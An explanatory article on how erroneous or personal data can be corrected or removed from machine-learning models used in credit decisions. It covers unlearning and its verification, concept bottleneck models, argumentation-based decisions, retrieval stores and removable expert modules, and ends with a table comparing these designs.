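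Removing a person's data from a model doesn't guarantee that the model won't produce it. A model trained without a certain phone number may still generate it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Similarly, a model may infer a person's health from her age and address if it has learned from people who resemble her. Such inference matters more to a credit applicant, because a bank's model is supposed to generalise from other customers to her. Even if the bank erased every row about her from its training data, the model could still score her using what it had learned from them.

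There may be no training document to remove about the murders that ChatGPT invented and attributed to Arve Hjalmar Holmen. OpenAI could still train the model to suppress the story, but it would have to write the forget set (the examples the model is trained to forget) itself.

### Why outsiders cannot easily verify a deletion

*Unlearning Imperative* (Kang, Bui and colleagues, 2025) found no widely accepted standard for verifying unlearning in language models. It distinguishes evaluation, which measures how well a method performs, from verification, which certifies that a deletion took place.

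Exact unlearning is difficult to verify even for someone who has the weights, because its definition compares the probabilities of all the models that training could produce, and an inspector sees only one. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that the same data can lead to different weights, and different data can lead to the same weights. Maini and colleagues cite a proof that in some situations an auditor can't establish whether unlearning happened even with a record of the whole training run.

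Querying the model provides weaker evidence of deletion. A model may not answer questions about a person because it has no information about them or because the developer trained it to refuse. A *membership inference attack* uses the model's response to a record, such as unusually high confidence, to estimate whether the record was in the training data. If the attack detects a record that was supposed to be deleted, the deletion probably failed, but if it doesn't, a better attack might still detect it.

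SISA offers a different kind of evidence, because anyone who trusts the procedure can trust the result. But Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest service provider, so an applicant would need an auditor to look up her shard, confirm that her rows were gone and check that the bank had retrained the right model. Xu and colleagues point out that the same information can also survive outside the model's weights, in search indexes, caches and the stored memories of AI agents, so the auditor would have to check those too.

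### Would deletion reverse the refusal?

The refused applicant may not have a row in the classifier's training data. The bank can train only on people whose repayment history it knows, and it has no such history for a new customer. If she repaid an earlier loan, her row probably raises the scores of people like her, so deleting it might lower her own score slightly.

If she does have a row, Guo and colleagues' proof limits its effect. Suppose the network stays frozen and the bank scales all embeddings to a length of at most 1. Deleting one row then changes the classifier's weights by at most

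2/(λ(n − 1))

The proof concerns the Newton step, but the same limit applies to fully retraining the classifier. It also applies to her sum, because her embedding has a length of at most 1. With 100,000 training rows and λ = 0.001, her sum can rise by at most 0.02, but she needs another 0.186 to reach the threshold. Deleting the debt from her own record and rerunning the application raises her sum by 0.5, at least 25 times as much.

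Differential privacy deliberately keeps this influence small. In its basic form, it requires that adding or removing one record changes the probability that training produces a model in any given set by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1 and training had a 10% chance of producing a model that approves her, deleting her row could raise that chance to about 11% at most. Stronger privacy protection of this kind in the bank's model therefore reduces how much she can gain from deletion.

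Bourtoule and colleagues think that a model trained with differential privacy still needs unlearning, because each record keeps some influence unless ε is zero, and then the model can't learn anything. Under Guo and colleagues' approximate standard, the model could already meet the removal guarantee, so the bank could leave it unchanged. The choice of standard matters to someone who wants her data removed for its own sake, but the bank would probably refuse her application under either one.

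A full retraining might still reverse her refusal by chance. If 37 of 100 equally good models approve her, retraining with new random numbers gives her roughly a 37% chance of approval, whether or not the bank deletes anything. To find out whether the deletion affected the decision, the bank would have to train many models with her row and many without it.

In SISA with a majority vote, deleting her data changes only one of the 20 models. If 14 of them vote to refuse her, changing that one vote can't reverse the result.

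### When deletion does matter

Deletion can change a decision that depends on only a few records. With λ = 0.001, the limit above exceeds 0.186 if the classifier has fewer than about 10,750 training rows, so deleting a single row could in principle reverse the refusal. Guo and colleagues found that unusual examples, such as oddly shaped handwritten digits, influenced a classifier most. A small lender with a few very unusual borrowers should therefore take a deletion request more seriously than a bank with millions of ordinary borrowers.

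Language models can also memorise facts from a few documents. If a lender asks a model to describe an applicant and its answer repeats an accusation from a single news article, removing that article's influence could change the description and then the decision. Maini and colleagues had private individuals like this applicant in mind when they designed TOFU, and they expect unlearning to be easier for people who appear in perhaps one article than for celebrities, whose names appear throughout the training data.

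An error can also affect a whole group. Suppose a fault in the bank's payment system recorded 5,000 borrowers from one town as defaulters although they had repaid. The model may then score everyone from that town much too low, even if any single row has only a limited effect. Deleting the 5,000 rows would help, but correcting them would help more, because the model would then be trained on these borrowers' repayments.

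Deletions can also affect people who did not ask for them. Pawelczyk and colleagues have studied how deletion requests can invalidate the recourse a lender has given other people. For example, suppose a lender calculates an applicant's score as 0.4 × income − 0.8 × debt, in units of €10,000, and requires a score of at least 0. An applicant who earns €30,000 follows the lender's advice to reduce her debt from €20,000 to €15,000, which brings her score to 0. Other customers then have their data deleted, and the lender retrains the model. If the weight on income falls from 0.4 to 0.399, her score becomes −0.003 and the lender refuses her again.

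A change this small would make no difference to most applicants, but it matters here because the advice left her right at the threshold. A safety margin or a contractual promise would protect her from deletions and other changes to the model.

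## Do models that decide through readable concepts or arguments make correction easier?

An applicant who can't read an embedding depends on the bank to test it, recompute it or retrain the network that produced it. The bank could avoid much of this by using a network that produces something people can read, such as a list of named facts or a set of arguments, and a simpler step that turns this output into the decision. The applicant could then dispute the readable output directly. This helps her only if the decision depends on what that output appears to mean, and the bank may lose some accuracy.

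### From named concepts to a decision

In a *concept bottleneck model*, a network g turns the input x into scores for named concepts, ĉ = g(x), and a second model f computes the decision from those scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed how to convert an ordinary neural network into one by shrinking one of its layers to a single number per concept and training each number to match labels supplied by people.

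Suppose the bank's network reads the applicant's 24 months of records and scores two concepts, "steady income" at 0.9 and "debt in collection" at 1. The second model computes 0.8 + 0.9 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.2, which again gives a score of 0.77 and a refusal. A loan officer who accepts that the debt belongs to someone else changes the 1 to a 0. The sum rises to 1.7 and the score to 0.85, which the applicant can check with a calculator. But the false entry is still in her record, so the network will probably make the same mistake about the debt the next time she applies.

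Koh and colleagues tested the idea on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly smaller typical error than an ordinary network (0.42 compared with 0.44, on a severity scale from 0 to 3). On the birds, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Correcting two X-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers copied the correct values from the dataset's labels, so no radiologists took part in this test.

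Engineers can train g and f separately on correct labels, or together by minimising

L_decision + λ L_concepts

where λ sets how much errors in the concepts count. Separately trained models graded the X-rays slightly less accurately at first, but were the most accurate once Koh and colleagues had corrected all ten concepts. When they trained both parts together with a λ of only 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error.

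### When a concept score carries hidden information

Corrections can backfire like this because a concept score may contain information beyond what its name suggests, a problem researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the bank's network scores "steady income" at 0.99 for salaried people who don't gamble and 0.80 for those who do. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept looks accurate, but the second model can use the gap to mark gamblers down. If a loan officer checks a gambler's payslips and changes the 0.80 to 1, the applicant's score rises because the officer has unknowingly removed the sign of gambling.

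*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Such leakage could be dangerous in medicine. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from local biopsies. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the model's concepts covers this. The model may therefore learn to encode signs of spread in its score for how aggressive the tumour looks. A doctor who corrected that score would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the tumour's appearance.

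Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing what the model's concept score reveals about the outcome with what the correct label reveals:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome y, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. If the true answer to "debt in collection?" removes 10% of the uncertainty about repayment and the model's score removes 25%, the leakage is 0.15. A second measure covers how much information the concept scores contain about one another.

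Leakage can be invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated shapes, and both identified nearly every concept and class correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model remained accurate, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images so that they are unrelated to the pictures. A model that decides through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. A design that needs no human concept labels leaked a lot of information about the class, because its final step could infer the class from small differences in the scores.

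The surest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 and train f separately on the correct labels. In the gambling example, 0.99 and 0.80 would both become 1. But this reduces accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts for bird photographs and skin lesions. Even a classifier given the true values of the remaining concepts was right only about 84% of the time, compared with nearly 100% with the full list.

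Models that don't round their scores can make up for missing concepts by leaking, and 14 of the 15 types that Parisini and colleagues compared leaked more when the concept list was incomplete. Some newer models represent each concept by a whole vector instead of one number. Their accuracy on the birds stayed essentially the same with up to 90% of the concepts removed, so their predictions can't have depended much on the named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is harmless and often necessary when concepts are missing. That may be right for accuracy, but a loan officer who overwrites a score still needs to know what other information it contains.

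A simple formula for f can also cause leakage. Simple formulas are the easiest for an applicant to check, but if the true relationship is more complicated, training distorts the concept scores to compensate. Using a simple formula increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

### Concepts from language models

Labelling every concept by hand is expensive, so newer systems use language models to propose the concepts, score them, or both. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports accuracy competitive with ordinary fine-tuned models on text classification. *AnyBottle* (2026) matched or exceeded the opaque networks it learned from on six image datasets, without human concept labels and with far fewer concepts than earlier methods. These results weaken the old objection that bottlenecks greatly reduce accuracy, although neither rules out leakage.

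Some corrections work as intended. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows a photograph that a model labelled "barbershop" because of a high score for a barbershop sign, although no sign was visible. Setting that one score to zero fixed the label.

The evidence for *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) is harder to apply to a dispute. These models describe an image in words and then classify the description. Adding one concept raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the 20 classes with the most errors. But the researchers chose the top-ranked concept for the correct class, so they had to know the answer first. A refused applicant may know that one fact is wrong without knowing which other fact would change the result.

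*Chat-CBM* (2025) uses a language model for the final step as well. Users can delete a concept or add one nobody had planned for, so the loan applicant might add "the debt belongs to someone else". But she can no longer recompute the result, because the final step is as opaque as any other answer from a language model. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) instead converts the final step into small decision trees. The trees show which combinations of concepts produced a prediction, so a reviewer with time to check only a few concepts can see which to check first.

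None of these systems shows how it gets from the input to the concept scores. The applicant can see that "debt in collection" has a score of 1, but not which entry led to it. This hardly matters if she has a document that shows whether she has such a debt. But a language model might propose a concept like "financially responsible", and she would have nothing to check that score against.

### Weighing arguments

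*Computational argumentation* represents the considerations behind a decision as arguments that support or attack one another. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) recommend it in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* because contesting a decision takes more than an explanation. The person contesting it must also give grounds for her challenge, the system must be able to correct what was wrong, and they may need several exchanges.

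Leofante and colleagues give the example of a lender that counts people as continuously employed only if they have had no career breaks, and refuses everyone else. An applicant who took parental leave could object to the refusal, to the step that turned her leave into a gap in employment, or to the rule itself. If she were instead given a list of influential features, she would learn only that career breaks mattered. They acknowledge that complete systems of this kind would take considerable engineering work.

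*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) applies argumentation to models that no one can look inside. The organisation and the applicant take turns, and each must answer the other's last argument with a stronger one. Arguments based on evidence, such as an identity card, are the strongest, and bare assertions are the weakest. The exchange can overturn the decision and may oblige the organisation to change its system, but it does not itself alter the model.

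Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use arguments to make the decision itself. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a *base score* between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is. A fixed rule called DF-QuAD then combines the attacking arguments, with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, and the supporting ones, with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on:

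A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

If the claim's own base score is b, its final strength is

- b − b(A − S) if the attack is at least as strong (A ≥ S)
- b + (1 − b)(S − A) if the support is stronger (S > A)

Freedman and colleagues accept a claim if its final strength is above 0.5. They tested the method on factual claims, but a bank could apply it to the claim that a loan applicant will repay, with a base score of 0.5. Her steady salary supports the claim with a strength of 0.4, and the $3,000 debt collection attacks it with a strength of 0.8. The attack is stronger by 0.4, so the claim ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, and the bank refuses her. She then sends the creditor's letter, which names another debtor. If the letter weakens the attack to 0.1, the support is stronger by 0.3, so the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 and the bank approves the loan.

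The letter enters the calculation as an argument against the attack, so it needs a score too:

| Score of the letter | Strength of the attack | Strength of the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter | 0.8 | 0.3 | Refused |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Refused |
| 0.875 | 0.1 | 0.65 | Approved |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | Approved |

Whoever scores the letter therefore decides the case. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses a similar framework, notes that an assessor has to supply the scores because the framework doesn't determine them. It also warns that removing an argument can matter more than a modest change in its score. Here, lowering the attack's score from 0.8 to 0.7 would raise the claim's score only from 0.3 to 0.35, but rejecting the attack would raise it to 0.7.

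The same false debt can produce two arguments. Suppose the language model adds a second argument, that the applicant's total debts are too high, and scores it 0.5. The combined attack is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the letter reduces only the first argument to 0.1, the combined attack is still 0.55 and the claim reaches only 0.425, so she has to notice that both arguments rest on the same entry.

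Freedman and colleagues prove that weakening an attacking argument never lowers the claim's final strength, but it may not raise it either. If another attacking argument has a strength of 1, the combined strength of the attacks stays at 1 regardless of how strong the others are.

The applicant can see how the scores lead to the decision, but not why the language model assigned them. A hidden preference, like the religious preference that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions, could raise an attack's score from 0.6 to 0.8, and the applicant would see only the 0.8.

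Much of the accuracy also depends on the claim's base score, an unexplained number that serves as the starting point before the arguments are weighed. In one test on medical claims, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right 85% of the time when it answered directly and 83% when it weighed one argument on each side and chose the base score itself. Accuracy fell to 74% when Freedman and colleagues fixed the score at 0.5, a neutral starting point that is fairer to an applicant who wants the arguments to decide her case.

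More recent models show a similar pattern. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) compared methods on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates, court cases and similar disputes. A language model that answered directly was right 74% of the time, compared with 66% for Freedman and colleagues' method with a neutral base score. Han and colleagues' method, which starts with an estimate from another opaque model and builds arguments from each speaker's statements, reached 78%. Replacing the initial estimate with 0.5 lowered this to 75%. When the initial estimate was confident, weighing the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

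### Letting the model read and a rule decide

In a simpler design, the language model only extracts facts from documents into fixed fields, and a published rule makes the decision from those fields. Suppose the employer considering the software candidate with the two-column CV offers an interview to anyone who has led a team for at least three years. The model misreads the scrambled columns and enters 0 years. The candidate sees the error, points to the four years on her CV, and gets her interview once the employer corrects the field.

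The extraction step is still opaque. If the model fills in each field correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, about 18% of candidates will have at least one error in ten fields. The employer should therefore show every candidate the extracted facts, because candidates may not suspect that theirs contain errors. The rule also ignores any fact that has no field, so a person would still need to consider a candidate's unusual experience.

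Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, tested a system close to this design on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model first turned four clinical guidelines into fixed arguments for and against nine treatments, each with conditions such as the patient's age. For each patient, the model only extracted the relevant facts. Software then dropped the arguments whose conditions the patient did not meet and weighed the rest with DF-QuAD.

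The system uses the same arguments and fields for every patient, so correcting one case can improve others. For one patient, it ranked surgery too highly because the model did not treat the tumour's location, in the thalamus, as ruling surgery out. Dejl and colleagues clarified the descriptions of two fields and slightly changed the scores of arguments about a radiotherapy option. After these changes, the share of recommendations for 360 invented patients that matched labels based on an oncologist's rules rose from 80% to 88%.

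A correction like this changes the system's logic as well as one person's result, without retraining a network. If a bank's model treats payments to the pharmacy as a sign of default, such a correction would help the pharmacy's customers, provided the bank had written the pattern down as an argument. But a mistaken or self-interested change would also affect everyone, so a bank could hardly let applicants make such changes without review.

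Before any corrections, the best version of the system matched 88% of the labels, about the same as language models that answered directly (86% and 88%). But its accuracy depended heavily on the settings, and the worst version matched only 44%. The patient descriptions were also short and generated from five facts, which are easier to extract than facts from a real medical file.

### The accuracy cost of a readable model

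A lender may not need a language model or a bottleneck if its data are already in a table with named columns, such as income and total debt. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She wrote, in a line that Freedman and colleagues quote, that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". She also disputed the claim that such models are usually less accurate on this kind of data. One of her examples was a list of three short rules that uses age, sex and past offences to predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS does.

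Newer models make it harder to defend the general claim that readable models are as accurate as opaque ones. *Tabular foundation models* are networks pretrained on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new table with little or no further training. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that one of them, TabPFN, outperformed carefully tuned collections of decision trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Those collections are also too large for a person to follow, so a bank can't use the comparison to estimate how much accuracy it would lose with a short formula. An applicant could still correct a value in a named column and ask for a rerun, but she could not check TabPFN's calculation herself.

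Transaction histories are a harder case for Rudin's argument, because someone has to turn them into columns first. Nubank's model lost only about 1% without the embedding, but it still used hundreds of conventional features, far more than most applicants could check. A formula short enough to work through by hand would probably lose more.

A bank can recover some of this accuracy if people use the readable model to correct its mistakes. Suppose an opaque model gets 5 decisions in 100 wrong and a readable one gets 6 wrong, 3 of them refusals. Nobody is likely to appeal against a wrong approval. If no one can correct the opaque model's errors, both models leave 5 wrong decisions in 100 once one in three wrongly refused applicants gets the refusal reversed.

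## Does keeping data outside the weights, or in separate modules, make correction easier?

A readable final step does little for an applicant if the fault lies in the past cases the model learned from. If a bank mistakenly recorded a borrower as a defaulter, the error changed the weights slightly, and nobody can find it there. Some designs instead keep past cases in a store that the model searches for each decision, so staff can correct a case by editing its entry. Others confine each dataset's influence to a separate part of the network, so staff can withdraw a dataset by removing that part. But all these systems still use some learned weights, which can undo much of the benefit.

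### A decision from five past cases

Suppose the credit bureau has deleted the stranger's debt, and the applicant tries a smaller lender. This lender stores an embedding and an outcome for every past loan instead of using a classifier. A network turns her record into an embedding, software finds the five stored embeddings closest to it, and the lender approves the loan if most of those five borrowers repaid.

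| Past borrower | Distance d from her | Recorded outcome | Weight e^−d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | Repaid | 0.819 |
| B | 0.3 | Defaulted | 0.741 |
| C | 0.5 | Defaulted | 0.607 |
| D | 0.6 | Repaid | 0.549 |
| E | 0.9 | Defaulted | 0.407 |

Three of the five are recorded as defaulting, so the lender refuses her. But B repaid, and his record is wrong because a clerk credited his last payments to another account. Once the lender corrects it, three of the five have repaid and she gets the loan. No weights change, and recounting the votes takes a fraction of a second.

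Many systems give closer cases more weight, as in the last column. Her score is then the share of the total weight that belongs to borrowers who repaid, which rises from 1.368/3.123 = 0.44 to 2.109/3.123 = 0.68.

Checking five files is far easier than checking a training set of millions. The applicant can't do it herself, though, because the file and the right to have it corrected belong to B. She can only ask the lender to verify the five outcomes. Correcting B's file also affects everyone else who has B among their five nearest cases. If B asked the lender to delete his record instead, the other four would split two to two, and the sixth-nearest borrower would decide the applicant's case.

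Few banks would base a loan on five cases, but tabular foundation models such as TabPFN work in a related way. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) writes their prediction as

ŷ = Φ_θ(D, x)

where x is the applicant's row, D is a table of past cases with known outcomes, and the weights θ stay fixed. If the bank corrects an outcome in D, the next prediction uses the corrected table. According to *Closing the Context Gap* (2026), TabPFN learned its weights from synthetic data, so those weights contain no real customers. But every row in D can affect the result. To find the rows that mattered to one applicant, the bank would have to change them and rerun the model.

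### Language models that look things up

A *retrieval-based model* looks up stored records when it answers, so some of its knowledge sits outside its weights. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) presented SILO, an early system built so that data could be removed. They trained its model, which has 1.3 billion weights, only on text with few legal restrictions, such as court decisions and openly licensed code. They put copyrighted books, news, emails and clinical notes in a separate store.

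They compared two ways of using the store. One finds the most similar passage and adds it to the prompt, as many chatbots with a search function do. The other, called kNN-LM, resembles the vote among borrowers. For every word in the store, it saves an embedding of the text before that word. To predict the next word after a text x, it finds the closest saved embeddings and lets their words vote. In its standard form, the formula is

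P_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ exp(−d(Enc(k), Enc(x)))

where the sum covers the stored texts k that the word y followed, Enc is the network that produces the embeddings, and d is the distance between them. The system then mixes the vote with the model's own prediction:

λ P_LM(y | x) + (1 − λ) P_kNN(y | x)

Min and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. On eight kinds of text that differed from its training data, SILO averaged 19.0 alone, 16.9 with passages in the prompt and 12.0 with kNN-LM. Pythia, a model of similar size trained on mostly restricted text, averaged 11.3. kNN-LM therefore closed about 90% of the gap on average, but results varied widely. With it, SILO did much better than Pythia on clinical notes but closed only half the gap on Wikipedia. Each test also used a store of the same kind of text as the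 test, and Pythia improved too when given a store.

Deleting text from the store, even a single document, stops it from contributing to any prediction. But because the store's vote is mixed with the network's prediction, a correction can fail to change a decision. Suppose the smaller lender mixes its vote with a network that scores the applicant at 0.30, and approves anyone above 0.50. If λ is 0.25, correcting B's outcome raises her score from 0.40 to 0.58. If λ is 0.7, her score rises only from 0.34 to 0.41, and the lender still refuses her.

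Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep facts out of the weights. They extracted 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia into a database and trained a model to query it when it needed a fact. The training loss excluded the values the database returned, so training did not push the weights to store them. A version with 382 million weights scored 31.9 for factual accuracy in biographies, compared with 14.0 for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34.0 for a Llama 2 model about 18 times its size. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, deleting database entries removed the information about those authors without any loss elsewhere.

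Deleting one entry may still not be enough. Raeesi and Roed ran 12,228 tests in which they deleted a fact under all its known names and then asked this model about it (*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, 2026). The model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time with the database switched off, and between 0.7% and 13.6% of the time with it on, depending on what else the database contained. For example, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the search found another entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of government.

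The 13.6% comes from databases that Raeesi and Roed deliberately filled with such near-duplicates. It is still high, given that the model had answered only about 33% of those questions correctly before the deletion. A bank's records probably contain near-duplicates too. The stranger's debt might appear as a collection entry, as part of a total and in a call-centre note, and the search could return any of them.

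### Removing a module

FlexOlmo, which Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) introduced in *FlexOlmo*, keeps data in the weights but separates the weights by owner. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer contains several alternative modules, called experts, and a router chooses among them for each word. The output of a layer is

y = Σ wᵢ Mᵢ(x)

where Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the sum covers the few experts the router scores highest, and wᵢ depends on the router's score for each.

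In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, engineers train all the experts together on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each data owner receives a copy of a model trained on public text and freezes it, including the layers that all experts share. The owner then trains one new expert on private data, which nobody else needs to see, along with the row of numbers the router uses to identify suitable inputs for that expert. Deleting the expert and its row leaves the weights as they would have been without that owner.

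FlexOlmo, trained on public text and three further datasets, averaged 47.8 across 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for a model trained only on the public text. A model trained jointly on all the same data scored 3.7 points higher, at 51.5, but needed twice the computation. With equal computation, the joint model was trained on only half the data and scored 46.3. Separate experts therefore lower the score only when there is enough computation to train jointly on all the data. In a larger version, removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks.

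The average of 47.8 was measured with an optional step that weakens the removal guarantee. After combining the experts, engineers tune all the router's rows together on public text that resembles each owner's data. If an owner later leaves, the remaining rows still reflect tuning done with that owner's expert present, so strict removal requires repeating the step. Without this tuning, the average is 46.7.

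Removing a module also doesn't remove copies of the same text in another owner's data or in the public set. Until an owner withdraws, some of their data may be recoverable from the weights. Shi and colleagues extracted 0.7% of a sample of mathematical documents from the combined model, compared with 0.1% from a model not trained on them.

The main drawback for an individual is that each module is trained on a whole dataset. To remove one borrower's record, the bank has to retrain the module without it, because removing the module would also discard everyone else's correct records. Modules are better suited to correcting errors that affect a group. If a bank had a separate module for the town where the 5,000 borrowers were wrongly recorded as defaulters, it could switch that module off the same day and retrain it on corrected outcomes.

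A successor, BAR, gives up some of this separation for better performance. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that freezing the shared layers worked badly when they trained experts to follow instructions and use tools, so they let each expert's training change those layers and then averaged the changed versions. BAR scored 49.1, compared with 50.5 for full retraining. Replacing its programming expert improved programming by 16.5 points and changed other abilities by less than 2. But an expert's data also affects the averaged layers, which remain after the expert is removed. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off in another merged model. Keeping the full average after removing an expert gave better predictions, but the paper recommends this only where perfect unlearning is unnecessary.

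Ordinary mixture-of-experts models do not allow this kind of removal, although their structure looks similar. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested whether groups of experts in a large model, Command A+, were responsible for particular languages or skills. Only one of six candidates, Arabic, passed under its stricter rule. In *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026), removing one expert that the model had selected for a subject did not reliably worsen its answers on that subject, possibly because other experts compensated. A bank that deleted a supposed credit expert from such a model would not know whose data it had removed.

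### When the corrected record does not change the answer

A language model that reads a corrected record may still answer from its weights. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, each with a sentence that contradicted what the models had learned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the sentence's answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When they had first given their own answers, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to override. When it had answered first, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the new answer for 84.6% of obscure subjects but only 53.8% of famous ones.

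This is fairly good news for the loan applicant, since a model is unlikely to have learned much about her in training. It also suggests that a bank should give the model the corrected file in a new conversation instead of asking it to reconsider a refusal in the same one. The model's general associations are more of a problem. A letter explaining that her pharmacy payments are for her mother doesn't contradict any stored fact about her, but the model may still associate such payments with default.

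Other tests have produced much worse results. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) used 1,000 questions on which the supplied evidence contradicted a model's remembered answer. An ordinary retrieval system resolved 8.4% of these conflicts, and the paper's own method resolved 54.2%. Jeripity Venkata attributes similar disagreements between older studies to differences in their set-ups. Models often kept their own answer when researchers had only swapped a name in a passage, but usually changed it when the passage was written to support the new answer. A bank therefore has to test its own prompts and documents rather than rely on a published figure.

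The sentences in Jeripity Venkata's test were false, so the 99% also shows how readily a model's answers follow a wrong record. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) calls this the compliance regime. If the bank's system had retrieved the stranger's debt, the model would probably have used it.

Keeping the old record beside the new one also causes problems. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions built from facts that had changed on Wikipedia. Given a correct passage and two irrelevant ones, a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights answered 93% of the questions correctly, and 4% of its answers were wrong or misleading. Adding the outdated passage changed these figures to 81% and 15%. Putting the newest passage first raised accuracy to 88%, but it reduced the accuracy of a smaller Qwen model from 54% to 41%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones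 may do better. Replacing the false entry is safer for a bank than only filing a correction next to it.

To save time, some systems store the numbers a model computes while reading a long document and reuse them for later questions. Replacing the entry is not enough in these systems, because those numbers were computed from the old version. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, gave a Llama model with 8 billion weights stored numbers of this kind along with a correction. On questions that required combining two facts, the model used a single realistic correction about a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time once 512 revisions had accumulated.

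The wording of the corrections made a large difference. The model used over 90% of corrections that named the question they answered, but it accepted false ones almost as often. "The $3,000 collection is not hers, so exclude it when you add up her debts" would probably work better than "collection entry: removed", but a dishonest applicant could probably use the same wording to hide a real debt. Rebuilding the saved reading from the corrected file avoids this problem but takes more computation.

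### The search depends on a learned representation too

All this assumes that the search finds the correction. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, the better of two embedding models included the correct passage in its first five results for 73% of questions, and the outdated passage for 55%. *ELITE* (2025) reports that nearly all the embedding models it tested ranked irrelevant text that imitated a question's wording above real evidence. A creditor's letter that never uses the words "loan" or "default" could rank below a standard form that does.

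Some retrieval failures are unavoidable. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that for any fixed embedding length, some collections contain combinations of documents that no query can return as the top results. For example, if each embedding is a single number and three documents are at 1, 2 and 3, no query can have the first and third as its two closest documents, because the second lies between them. If the first is the debt entry and the third is the letter that refutes it, a search for two documents will never return both. Longer embeddings allow more combinations, but not all of them in a large enough collection.

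For the smaller lender, the embedding also determines who counts as similar. Suppose its network places customers of a certain pharmacy close together, and several of them defaulted. An applicant who uses that pharmacy then gets those defaulters as her nearest cases. Every stored outcome may be correct, in which case there is no entry to fix. The lender would have to retrain the network, recompute every stored embedding and accept that many other applicants would get different nearest cases. If the lender describes the five cases, she can at least see that they have little in common with her except the pharmacy, a clue that an ordinary classifier would not have given her.

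### How the designs compare

An ordinary network is enough for the stranger's debt, since a rerun corrects the score. The other designs help when the error is in past cases, a stored fact or a whole dataset. Such errors are especially hard to remove from ordinary weights when the data comes from tables. *When Retain Constraints Conflict* (2026) explains that, in language models trained on tables, a row to forget can closely resemble rows to keep, and protecting those rows restricts the changes needed to remove it. The accuracy figures below come from different tests, so they give only a rough idea of how much accuracy each design loses.

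| Design | What can be corrected | Speed | Effect on other people's decisions | Accuracy cost | Can an outsider verify the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | The input; the weights only through retraining | Immediate for the input, slow for the weights | None for the input; retraining can change anyone's score | None, as this is the baseline | A rerun, with query access; not a change to the weights |
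| Sharded training (SISA) | Any training row | Retraining of one shard | Usually small, since one model's vote changes | Under 2 points on shopping records, 19 on ImageNet | Only with an auditor's access to the shards |
| Editable model | A named fact | Quick for one fact, slower for a growing list | Can alter answers about other subjects | Small on general tests with the best methods, but sometimes severe | Partly, by asking questions in many wordings |
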